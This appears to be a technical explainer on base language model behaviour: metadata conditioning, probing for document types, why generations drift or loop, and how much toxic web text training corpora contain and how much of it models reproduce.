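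The address lowered the average toxicity score both for the model trained with addresses and for a standard model trained without them. The effect was larger for the model trained with addresses, and Gao and colleagues report that its score was several times lower than that of the standard model given no address. The standard model's result is more relevant here because that model is an ordinary base model. Its lower score fits the document-type account, in which the address makes encyclopedia text more likely and abusive text less likely. But the classifier measured only toxicity, so the scores don't show whether the texts became encyclopedia articles.

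The model trained with web addresses also answered questions better after some addresses than others. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% after the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% after the address of a trivia website. Invented quiz-site addresses raised its average over ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%, but raised the standard model's average only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

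Adding addresses also let the model match a standard one after training on 160 billion tokens instead of 240 billion. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average score, which suggests that the addresses helped by marking which documents belonged together and didn't need to be meaningful.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, also found that full addresses sped up training, but they couldn't reproduce the improvement that Gao and colleagues reported for their method. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain this. Labels for a document's topic and format, with 24 categories of each, didn't speed up training, though users could still steer the output with them. The labels may not have sped up training because a document's first lines already reveal its topic and format, but the study didn't test this.

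### Does the model need to represent document types?

A language model only predicts tokens, and the formula does not require it to contain anything like a list of document types. The sum over types follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any model that fits the corpus, whatever happens inside it. An impossibly large table recording how often each token follows each context would give the same predictions without any types. The choice of types is also flexible. One could divide forum introductions into those on gardening forums and those on gaming forums, and the sum would still hold.

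There is a mathematical reason to expect a language model to be more than a lookup table. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem about sequences whose probability doesn't depend on the order of their items. Learning to predict the next item in such a sequence is equivalent to inferring the sequence's hidden source. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real text, where word order matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that it may still hold approximately for a document's topic, because an article about a storm is still about a storm if its sentences are shuffled.

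They tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. On artificial documents made from five topics, the probe identified the main topic in 82.8% of cases in the easiest setting and 70.5% in the hardest. A statistical model designed for the task scored 87% and 79.6%. They also found topic information in the activations of GPT-2 and Llama 2 on real text.

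Later studies found similar information about other hidden properties. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used small models trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states. The models' activations contained the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states, and these probabilities are close to the weights in the formula. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025), Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues predicted the genre of a text from the activations of Mistral 7B. Their best F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 98% on one dataset and 71% on another.

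A greeting is a short prompt, and Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied short prompts directly in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated text from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Some models saw only the text. Others also saw labels for one, three or all five choices on half of their training sequences. They then gave every model an unlabelled opening and checked whether it could complete the sequence grammatically.

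| Labels during training | 5-token opening | 10-token opening | 25-token opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Probes gave a matching result. After five tokens, they could identify the grammar from the activations of the model trained without labels, but did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels. Models that often receive a label apparently learn less about recognising the source from a few words. Most base models train without labels, so they have to infer the source from the opening words. Higuchi and colleagues found almost no difference in average loss between the models, so average loss alone isn't enough to judge how well a model recognises a document type from a short prompt.

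A probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose the next token or has a separate part that selects a document type. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had to train an adapted version of a base model to get a similar part, a router that picks a reasoning strategy from the prompt. A generator then writes a response that follows that strategy. The paper concerns ways of reasoning rather than kinds of document, but it suggests that an ordinary base model doesn't contain an explicit choice that researchers can read directly.

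There is also evidence that real models depart from Bayes' rule. If a system follows the rule on data whose order doesn't matter, adding items it has generated itself may change its predictions in any one run but should not change them on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which language models did not meet this condition, and the researchers who ran them concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

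The weights can also be badly wrong as predictions of what a model writes. With no prompt, the weight of each type should equal its share of the corpus. But OLMo 3, when given no prompt, wrote code far more often than its training documents would suggest. It was sampled at a temperature below 1, while the formula assumes a temperature of exactly 1. The account therefore explains why a greeting can lead to a forum post or a sales letter more reliably than it predicts how often each will appear.

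## Why does text that starts normally go off course?

A base model can open with a sensible forum post and end in an unrelated licence, a jumble of loosely connected claims, or one sentence repeated for pages. This can happen because the program keeps sampling after the document has ended, small errors build up, a phrase becomes more likely each time it appears, or a random draw picks a token that doesn't belong in the text.

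### Running past the end of a document

A base model predicts the end of a document the same way it predicts words. When a forum post looks complete, the token that separates documents becomes likely. A program normally stops once it draws that token. In the experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, each passage ended at the separator or after 200 tokens. A program that ignores the separator, or that must reach a fixed length, keeps generating text past the end of the document.

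After a separator, a model such as GPT-3 begins a new document. The original prompt is no longer evidence about the document type, so the model writes much as it would with no prompt. Beam's output after a separator is harder to predict because its training left out each document's first token.

Both parts of the output read normally, and the change comes where one text ends naturally and another begins. Many interfaces hide special tokens, so a reader may see a recipe turn into a court judgment with no visible boundary.

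An abrupt change can also happen within one document. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 a sentence about stranded whales, and one sample continued with "Pumping Station #3 shut down due to construction damage", followed by a link to a list of killer whale disasters. News pages often show headlines from other stories next to an article, so the model may have been imitating a single page. The raw tokens would show whether it instead produced a separator and began a new document.

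Cutting documents to fit training sequences may also teach a model to write about people and things that its context hasn't introduced. If a cut separates a biography from its first paragraph, for example, the next sequence begins with "she" and never gives a name. Ding and colleagues found that most documents in their data had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so the usual method mainly cuts documents that would have fitted whole into a sequence. They also found that fewer cuts led to fewer fabrications, which supports this explanation but doesn't show how often cuts make a text change subject.

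### Small errors that build up

During training, a model always continues real text, but during generation it continues text it has partly written itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. One odd token makes the context less like the training data, which can make the next prediction worse and another odd token more likely.

If every token has a 1% chance of being implausible, the chance that a text of n tokens contains at least one implausible token is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. In the last column of the table, each token's chance rises to 2% after the first implausible token.

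| Length in tokens | Chance of at least one implausible token | Average number if the chance stays at 1% | Average number if it rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 | 1.37 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 | 9.0 |

The first two results columns assume that errors are independent. If errors make further errors more likely, a text of 500 tokens contains nearly twice as many errors as it would if they were independent. But the independence assumption also leaves out recovery and treats all tokens as equally important.

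*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this objection. It points out that current models write several pages that hold together and often correct themselves along the way. It proposes that a few key tokens determine whether a text stays coherent, while grammar and context almost fix the rest. If k of n tokens are key, the chance of a correct text is roughly

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

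where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. With invented numbers, suppose that 25 of 500 tokens are key and have an error rate of 1%, and the others have a rate of 0.01%. The text then has a 74% chance of being correct, compared with 0.7% if all 500 tokens had an error rate of 1%.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds that a single wrong token is fatal only if the output has to match a target exactly. In most writing, an error does damage when it changes the meaning so much that the intended one can't be recovered. Writing "big" instead of "large" does no harm, but a wrong name in the first line of a biography can affect everything after it.

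*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) measured whether errors accumulate. It used a result from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert. If a model's average error per token is ε when the preceding text is real, its total error over T tokens of its own text is between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε, in the worst case.

In one experiment, the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, received the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote up to 512 tokens for each. The true probabilities of Wikipedia text are unknown, so the experiment estimated them with a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikitext-103. The total error grew almost with the square of the text's length. Error accumulation added 61% to the error under greedy decoding and 39% when sampling at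 a temperature of 1.

One of their samples shows this drift. The prompt described a captain's failed attempt to break the Union blockade of Savannah during the American Civil War. The continuation turned him into a merchant vessel, moved to January 1816 and reported that Jefferson had died and been buried in Savannah. It kept mentioning ships and Savannah but no longer followed the original story.

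The training loss doesn't measure this accumulation, because it only covers predictions made after real text. In the experiment, the correlation between perplexity, which is computed from the loss, and the error per token was 0.9997 on a logarithmic scale, but perplexity's correlation with the accumulated error, adjusted for length, was only 0.40.

There is also evidence that models recover. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if a model's own text misleads it, the model should write better after a real passage than after one it has written. They trained a model on Wikitext-103, gave it passages of both kinds, 20 to 60 words long, and scored the continuations on five measures of quality and diversity. Scores after real passages were between 0.998 and 1.008 times those after the model's own passages, and this ratio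 barely rose as the passages got longer.

Shuffling the words of the real passages did more damage. On one quality measure, intact passages gave scores 6% higher than shuffled ones at 20 words and 10% higher at 60. Even so, after 120 shuffled words from an article about an air force officer, the model returned to readable sentences about air force commanders. He et al. concluded that exposure bias causes a limited loss of quality that doesn't seem to grow during generation.

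The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The study by He and colleagues tested much shorter texts, so it provides little evidence about drift after 500 tokens. Arora and colleagues tested longer texts, but they used another language model as their standard, and their measure doesn't match human judgement well. It gave nucleus sampling at 0.94 more excess error than unrestricted sampling, 49% against 39%. Holtzman and colleagues used a larger GPT-2 model and a score that combines human ratings with diversity. They found nucleus sampling at 0.95 much better, with a score of 0.97 against 0.67 for unrestricted sampling. The evidence therefore supports some drift in long texts, but it doesn't show that every long text must collapse.

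### Phrases that make their own repetition more likely

Holtzman and colleagues measured how often each decoding method leads to a loop, using 5,000 continuations per method from GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). They counted an output as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The table also gives the perplexity of the output, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between at each token. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the text with the highest overall probability.

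| Method | Outputs ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| 40 most likely tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Unrestricted sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Loops have a very low perplexity, which means the model gives them a high probability. Human text is much less predictable, and Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious. The model outputs they studied were at most 200 tokens long. Kwon and Zou's outputs were much longer, and 6.8% of them looped even with nucleus sampling.

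Once a phrase has appeared, it becomes more likely to appear again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by repeating a sentence up to 100 times in a model's input and recording each token's probability at each repetition. Their 750-million-parameter model was trained on Wikitext-103. They tested 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words.

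When a sentence appeared a second time, more than 90% of its tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. With further repetitions, their probabilities rose almost steadily and then levelled off. Even the random strings showed this effect, but it was stronger for sentences that had a high probability on their first appearance. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often.

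Small increases in the probability of each token make a whole sentence much more likely to repeat. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the chance of drawing the entire sentence again is about 0.1%. At 0.9 per token it is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes this repetition as a self-reinforcing state that is difficult to leave. Sampling from the full distribution can still end the loop by drawing a different token, but nucleus sampling at 0.95 can't while each repeated token has a probability above 0.95, because that token is then the only candidate.

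Human writing contains few direct examples of this behaviour. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 immediately repeat the previous one. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attribute the behaviour to the training loss. The loss depends on the probability of the right token and only weakly on which token ranks first, but greedy decoding uses only the ranking. The loss also scores one token at a time instead of the whole output.

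In one set of tests, 43% of the short word sequences in greedy output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also favoured repetition when predicting the next word of human text. Its top prediction had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. This bias therefore can't come only from errors in the model's own output.

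Welleck and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each earlier token in the context that isn't the correct next token. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a wrong repeat with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01. They report less repetition with about the same perplexity on real text, so changing the loss can reduce loops without changing the data.

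Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that the data matter more. They measured how repetitive a text is by the share of its two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. For each of five datasets, which included Wikipedia articles, legal opinions and scientific papers, they sorted the texts into six groups by this measure and trained a GPT-2 model on each group. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and repetition was more than ten times as common in the output as in the training text.

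They then trained models on whole datasets while randomly hiding repeated phrases from the part of the model that looks back at earlier words. On Wikitext-103, repetition in greedy output fell from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 38.3%. Perplexity on real text got worse, from 22.0 to 28.3, because earlier mentions of a word often help a model predict later ones. An article about generals, for example, has to keep using the word "generals".

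Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies work because they penalise repeated words. They tested this with a training method that normally penalises every word in the context. Repetition in the output fell from 47.1% to 17.5% when the penalty applied only to repeated words, and to 23.0% when it applied to the same number of random words. This supports their view that repeated words matter more, but the random penalty still halved repetition, so penalising repeated words may not be the whole explanation.

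Another possible explanation for looping is a mechanism in the trained network. Induction heads are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They are useful for names and set phrases, but they could also copy a whole sentence again and again. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that researchers haven't settled how much of looping comes from the data and how much from the network. Experiments that change the training data can show cause and effect, but they cover only a few models, usually trained in one way. The two explanations may be compatible. The paper cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training data determines whether induction heads form.

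Loops also persist in recent models. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) says they are most visible in long chats, in small models that people run on their own computers, and in models whose parameters are stored with less precision to save memory. To prevent loops, many programs lower the probability of every token that has already appeared, but this also discourages repetition that the text needs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested a strong penalty of this kind on one model. In 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, the code ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. The penalty also turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

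*Don't Repeat Yourself* proposes a narrower penalty, called DRY, that applies only to tokens that would continue repeating an earlier passage. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested it on eight models that wrote up to about 16,000 tokens, including post-trained models such as Llama 3.3 70B. At a temperature of 1, 95–100% of outputs looped without the penalty and 27–38% looped with it. The penalty also made the outputs more varied, but their quality ratings changed by at most 0.2 points, so loops weren't the only fault in these long texts.

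### Unlikely tokens that add up

Unrestricted sampling almost never loops, but its output is much less predictable than human text, as the table above shows. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the many very unlikely tokens, which they call the unreliable tail. If 100,000 tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, a program will draw one of them 1% of the time. At that rate, as in the earlier example, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one implausible token.

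A draw from the tail often appears as a single out-of-place element in otherwise fluent text. In the whale experiment, unrestricted sampling produced a report on the migration of the "umidauda", an animal that doesn't exist. The invented word then became part of the context for the rest of the text. Sampling from the tail can therefore introduce the first error, and exposure bias can make its effects worse.

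Nucleus sampling and similar methods discard the least likely tokens. Finlayson and colleagues explain why this can work. Suppose a model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the model assigns at least 0.95 of its probability correctly and can misplace at most 0.05. A token that could never occur at that point in the text therefore has a probability of at most 0.05, and discarding every token at or below 0.05 removes all such tokens. More generally, if the model underestimates the logarithm of any token's probability by at most δ, a threshold of 1 − exp(−δ) removes all the impossible tokens.

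In the earlier example with "Hello", this threshold would keep "Kitty", with a probability of 0.07, and remove "1998", with 0.03, even if "1998" were a good continuation. Nobody knows the largest underestimate for a real model either, so the proof shows why a cutoff can work but can't be used to choose its value.

Part of the error comes from the model's design. GPT-2 computes scores for about 50,000 tokens from only about a thousand numbers, so it can't set every probability independently. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, can make an unsuitable token more probable than a suitable but rare one. No probability threshold can then remove the unsuitable token and keep the suitable one.

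Finlayson and colleagues used the model's output weights to identify some of these cases. With settings close to greedy decoding, their method made the output of all four GPT-2 sizes about 2 to 3 points more similar to human text on a 100-point scale. At more common settings, no method was consistently best.

A strict cutoff removes the tail but makes loops more likely, since it can leave only one candidate. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* tested a rule that excludes the tail but always keeps at least two tokens, with the temperature raised to 2. Keeping at least two tokens reduced the share of outputs ending in a loop from 75% to 2%, without a loss of quality. However, the long texts were still poor under every sampling method.

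### What better data could change

A program can avoid sampling past the end of a document by stopping at the separator. Better data can't prevent this error. Developers can also avoid most unnecessary cuts to documents by packing them differently, which adds very few training sequences. For a web corpus that filled about 260 million sequences, the packing method used by Ding and colleagues added only 6,253.

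Better data can reduce accumulating errors by making each prediction more accurate. But no collection of human writing can remove the mismatch between training and generation, because the model still has to continue its own text. Some methods address this by training on the model's own text. Welleck and colleagues had a model generate passages and penalised the repeats in them, which substantially reduced repetition in fewer than 1,500 updates. Xu and colleagues instead trained on artificial passages that repeated one sentence, and penalised the model unless the sentence's probability fell with each repetition. This also reduced loops, without making perplexity worse.

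More or cleaner data could make the tail more accurate, but it can't remove the softmax bottleneck, which comes from the size of the model's internal representation.

The choice of data has its clearest effect on loops. Li and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three sets of instructions and responses. Before this training, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in its greedy output were repeats. The figure fell to 15.1% after training on Alpaca, which contains little repetition, and rose to 54.1% after training on a more repetitive set made from Wikipedia text. A mixture of the two gave 41.6%. The datasets also differed in other ways, such as subject and style, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole difference.

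Making the model larger helped less. In the OPT models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters but little beyond that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. The repetition in these experiments occurs within a single text, so removing duplicate documents from a corpus would leave most of it.

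## How much fringe material is in web data, and does the model reproduce it in proportion?

Audits of web corpora usually classify a few percent of pages as hateful, toxic or sexually explicit. In the most direct comparisons between base models and their training data, from 2020 and 2021, unprompted output contained toxic text less often than the training data, although differences in length and subject make the two rates hard to compare. The prompt and the choice of corpus both changed the rate of toxic output considerably.

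### What a crawl contains

Crawlers store pages regardless of their content, so crawls include fringe pages. The Common Crawl release for November and December 2020 held 2.6 billion pages. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) took a random 1% of the release's files, filtered the pages by language, and searched the remaining 5.8 million for sexual content and hate speech.

They detected sexual content with a list of terms from adult websites. For hate speech, they compared a list of hateful terms with two classifiers, HateSonar (trained on text from Twitter and web forums) and DELIMIT (a neural network trained on social media text).

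| Detector | Share of pages flagged |
|---|---|
| At least 1 sexual term | 2.36% |
| At least 3 sexual terms | 1.36% |
| At least 10 sexual terms | 0.73% |
| At least 1 hateful term | 17.78% |
| At least 3 hateful terms | 6.38% |
| At least 10 hateful terms | 1.16% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% |

A page with ten sexual terms is more likely to be pornographic than a page with one, which may be about health. About 43,000 pages in the sample met even the strictest threshold for sexual terms, which suggests around 4 million in the full release after the same language filter.

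With a threshold of three terms, the three methods for hate speech gave similar totals, between 4.0% and 6.4%, but they often flagged different pages. The term list found racial slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were adult pages describing violence against particular ethnic groups. Between 6.4% and 15.6% of pages were flagged by at least one method, depending on how much the methods overlapped. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that the true share is about 5%.

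Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, examined ten existing training corpora. A classifier found toxic language in 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, and a search for listed toxic terms found it in 0.01% to 16.6%. Some of the corpora consist of code, scientific papers or image captions, so these ranges reflect different kinds of text as well as different amounts of abuse.

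Elazar and colleagues also found spam and boilerplate that a toxicity detector would miss. C4, a filtered English corpus from Common Crawl, contained many pages that rearranged the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. Nearly 0.01% of RedPajama's 930 million documents, or about 90,000, looked like usernames or titles from pornographic sites. In the OSCAR corpus, 1.8 million documents consisted of the same notice about registering to log in. These made up 0.4% of the corpus, more than half the share of pages with ten or more sexual terms in Luccioni and Viviano's sample.

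We can learn little about fringe material from a list of the largest websites in a corpus. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), C4 leans heavily towards Wikipedia articles, patents and US news. But Elazar and colleagues found that *The New York Times*, the website with the most pages in C4, supplied less than 0.05% of its pages. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues counted the websites in a cleaned crawl of 200 billion tokens. About 18,500 had more than 1,000 pages each, and 14.7 million had fewer.

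Nobody can review that many websites by hand, so Wettig and colleagues trained classifiers to sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Topic and format were almost independent, scoring about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means they are fully independent and 1 means one completely determines the other. These labels describe the mixture better than a list of websites does, but they don't isolate fringe content. For instance, the category for forums and comment sections can include both gardening advice and racist abuse.

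Developers sometimes leave fringe pages in a corpus to avoid losing other text. *GlotCC* (2024) describes a corpus for minority languages whose developers used a blocklist that labels 3.5 million web domains as adult. They kept the labelled pages and let users decide whether to remove them, mainly because the list also flags harmless sites. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the developers of that open English corpus removed some hateful and sexual text, but chose a lenient threshold to keep the corpus large.

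### Toxic pages in GPT-2's training data

*RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), is the best-known study connecting such pages to a model's output. They examined WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each contains about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to. OpenWebText includes only links from Reddit posts with a popularity score of at least 3.

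Gehman and colleagues classified 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of WebText as toxic. The WebText share is about 340,000 documents, even though OpenAI had blocked links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities.

Popularity on Reddit doesn't exclude fringe content, because members of fringe communities also vote for links they like. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3%, had been linked on subreddits that Reddit had banned or placed under restricted access ("quarantined"). WebText doesn't include its documents' web addresses, so Gehman and colleagues could trace only the documents that also appear in OpenWebText, at least 2.3 million. Of these, at least 63,000 had been linked on banned or quarantined subreddits. About 40,000 had appeared on The_Donald, a quarantined subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 on the banned subreddit WhiteRights.

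These documents were more toxic than those from other subreddits. But members of a banned subreddit can also link to ordinary news reports, so some of the 63,000 may not be hateful. Among the traced documents whose source had a reliability rating, at least 12% came from news sites rated low or mixed.

### What a toxicity score measures

Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is toxic. Its developers define a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

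Three of the researchers judged samples themselves and agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. A classifier that is less accurate on model output can make a model seem more or less toxic than its training data when it isn't.

Classifier errors matter most when toxic text is rare. In a made-up example, 100 of 10,000 texts are toxic, and a classifier flags 80 of them along with 2% of the 9,900 harmless texts. It flags 278 texts in total, of which 198 are harmless. The measured rate is therefore 2.8%, almost three times the true rate of 1%.

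The errors also affect some kinds of text more than others. Perspective and similar classifiers often rely on individual words, so they can flag a harmless sentence such as "I'm a gay man". Gehman and colleagues found that text resembling African American English tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.21 in the web sentences they studied. Code can also score too high. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher models, found the highest toxicity scores in the training corpus in GitHub code and books, and suggests that the classifier may be uncertain about such unfamiliar text.

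The choice of label can also change which corpus looks worse. WebText had about twice OpenWebText's share of toxic documents, but Perspective labeled less of it as threatening (4.2% versus 5.5%) or flirtatious (4.3% versus 7.9%).

Toxic text is only part of fringe content. A politely written conspiracy article or an advertisement for fake medicine may get a very low toxicity score. The GPT-2 and Gopher experiments therefore provide evidence about abusive language, but not about how often a model writes spam or conspiracy theories.

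### What happened when GPT-2 trained on different documents

Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity without a prompt by giving the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, only its end-of-text token. They sampled up to 20 tokens per text at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The probability that a set of 25 samples contained at least one toxic text was 0.33.

They then trained one copy of this model further on about 152,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, which had an average toxicity score of 0.021. They trained another copy on the same number of documents from the most toxic end, which had an average score of 0.591.

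The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 samples was toxic. The prompts are the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After training on non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| After training on toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The difference between 0.09 and 0.93 is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the documents. Both copies started from the same model and trained with the same settings for three passes over the same number of documents. They also predicted ordinary web text about equally well, with perplexities of 18.57 and 18.53. Comparing GPT-2 with another model would give much weaker evidence, since the two would also differ in size, tokenizer and training procedure.

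The experiment doesn't show which feature of the toxic documents caused the change. These documents probably also differed in subject and style, so the model may have learned to write more like a forum or an opinion column. The researchers used Perspective both to select the documents and to score the output, so the model may partly have learned words that raise Perspective's scores. They also used the extremes of the corpus at the end of training, so removing the toxic 4.3% of documents before training a model from scratch might have a smaller effect than either copy suggests.

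The figures for non-toxic prompts overstate the risk from ordinary prompts. Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 sentences from each of four toxicity ranges, so toxic sentences are much more common in their sample than on the web. In many of these sentences the abuse comes in the second half, so even a harmless first half, used as a prompt, may suggest a toxic continuation. The prompts that most reliably led to toxic text were often toxic themselves. Others were harmless but ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase such as "full of".

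A prompt can also influence the output more than a source label does. When the label was the only input, CTRL's code for Wikipedia led to much less toxic output than its code for general web links. After non-toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic sample was 0.44 with the Wikipedia code and 0.50 with the web code.

### Comparing documents with short samples

The chance of drawing at least one toxic text grows with the number of draws, just as a longer text is more likely to contain an implausible token. For 25 independent draws from WebText, each with a 4.3% chance of being toxic, the chance is 1 − 0.957²⁵, or about 67%.

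| Share of toxic texts | 25 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 2.1%, as in OpenWebText | 41.2% | 88.0% | over 99.9% |
| 4.3%, as in WebText | 66.7% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |

*GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, found that even after prompts with low toxicity, at least one of 25 continuations was very likely to be toxic. A single abusive sample therefore doesn't show that a model writes abuse often.

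GPT-2 has a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 samples, half the 67% chance of finding one in 25 documents from its own corpus. The 33% chance implies that about 1.6% of GPT-2's samples were toxic, compared with 4.3% of the documents. On these figures, the model seems to produce toxic text less than half as often as it appears in the corpus.

But the model's samples had at most 20 tokens, while Elazar and colleagues found that the median OpenWebText document had 634. They used a different tokenizer, but a sample is still only about 3% as long as a typical document. A document may be toxic because of one paragraph near the end, and a sample that stops after the first sentence would miss it. However, an insult may affect a short sample's score more than a long article's. It isn't clear from length alone which effect is larger.

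The copy of GPT-2 trained on toxic documents suggests how large the mismatch can be. Almost every document in its additional training data scored above 0.5 for toxicity, but only about 10% of its samples were toxic, based on its 0.93 probability of producing at least one toxic sample in 25. The model's original training may partly explain the difference, but many toxic documents probably also begin harmlessly. If so, 20-token samples from the original GPT-2 also understate how toxic its full documents would be.

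### Do models amplify toxic text?

A fairer comparison uses longer samples and the full range of scores. DeepMind trained the Gopher models, which have 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on a corpus called MassiveText. For each model, the researchers drew 25,000 unprompted samples of up to 100 tokens, again with nucleus sampling at 0.9. They scored these samples and some of the training text with Perspective.

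| Text | Average score | Share above 0.5 | Score exceeded by 5% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.098 | 0.8% | 0.296 |
| 44-million-parameter model | 0.079 | 0.6% | 0.240 |
| 7.1-billion-parameter model | 0.072 | 0.4% | 0.192 |
| 280-billion-parameter model | 0.075 | 0.4% | 0.223 |

All three measures were lower for the models than for the training text, and toxicity didn't increase with model size. *Scaling Language Models* concludes that unprompted models don't amplify the toxicity in their data. This result is stronger than the comparison with GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the models reproduced each kind of document accurately. Without a prompt, OLMo 3 wrote far more code than its training documents would suggest. If the Gopher models similarly overproduced less toxic kinds of document, such as encyclopedia articles, their average toxicity could be lower than the training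 text's even if their forum posts were as abusive as real ones.

The result also applies only to text generated without a prompt. When researchers gave the Gopher models increasingly toxic prompts, the larger models' continuations became more toxic than the smaller models', though almost always less toxic than the prompts. In one example, the prompt called a US senator racist and sexist. The smallest model soon changed the subject, while the largest added more accusations. A larger model is probably better at recognising the kind of text in its prompt, so it continues an insult with more insults. It can also continue a polite prompt politely. With a prompt that described a respectful conversation, toxicity didn't rise with model size.

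The Gopher researchers also compared models trained on different corpora. Without a prompt, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on MassiveText had a 19% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 samples. A model of the same size trained on C4, whose developers had removed pages containing words from a blocklist, had a 12% chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had a 42% chance. GPT-2 differs from the other two in more than its data, but the comparison between C4 and MassiveText suggests the choice of corpus matters. Among the models trained on MassiveText, increasing the size from 44 million to 280 billion parameters reduced the chance only from 20% to 15%.

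The main evidence for amplification comes from *Leashing the Inner Demons* by Xu, He and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-2 Large 5,000 story prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and generated up to 200 tokens for each. The stories' toxicity scores averaged about 0.21, compared with 0.133 for 5,000 passages from WebText. They suggest that GPT-2 gives rare words slightly too much probability, and that many toxic words are rare.

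Their results make this explanation doubtful. The average score was 0.216 when they allowed only the ten most likely tokens at each step, which excludes nearly all rare words, and 0.209 when they allowed 40. The difference from WebText may instead come from the prompts, since stories contain more violence and conflict than most web pages. A better test would compare the model's stories with stories people wrote for the same prompts.

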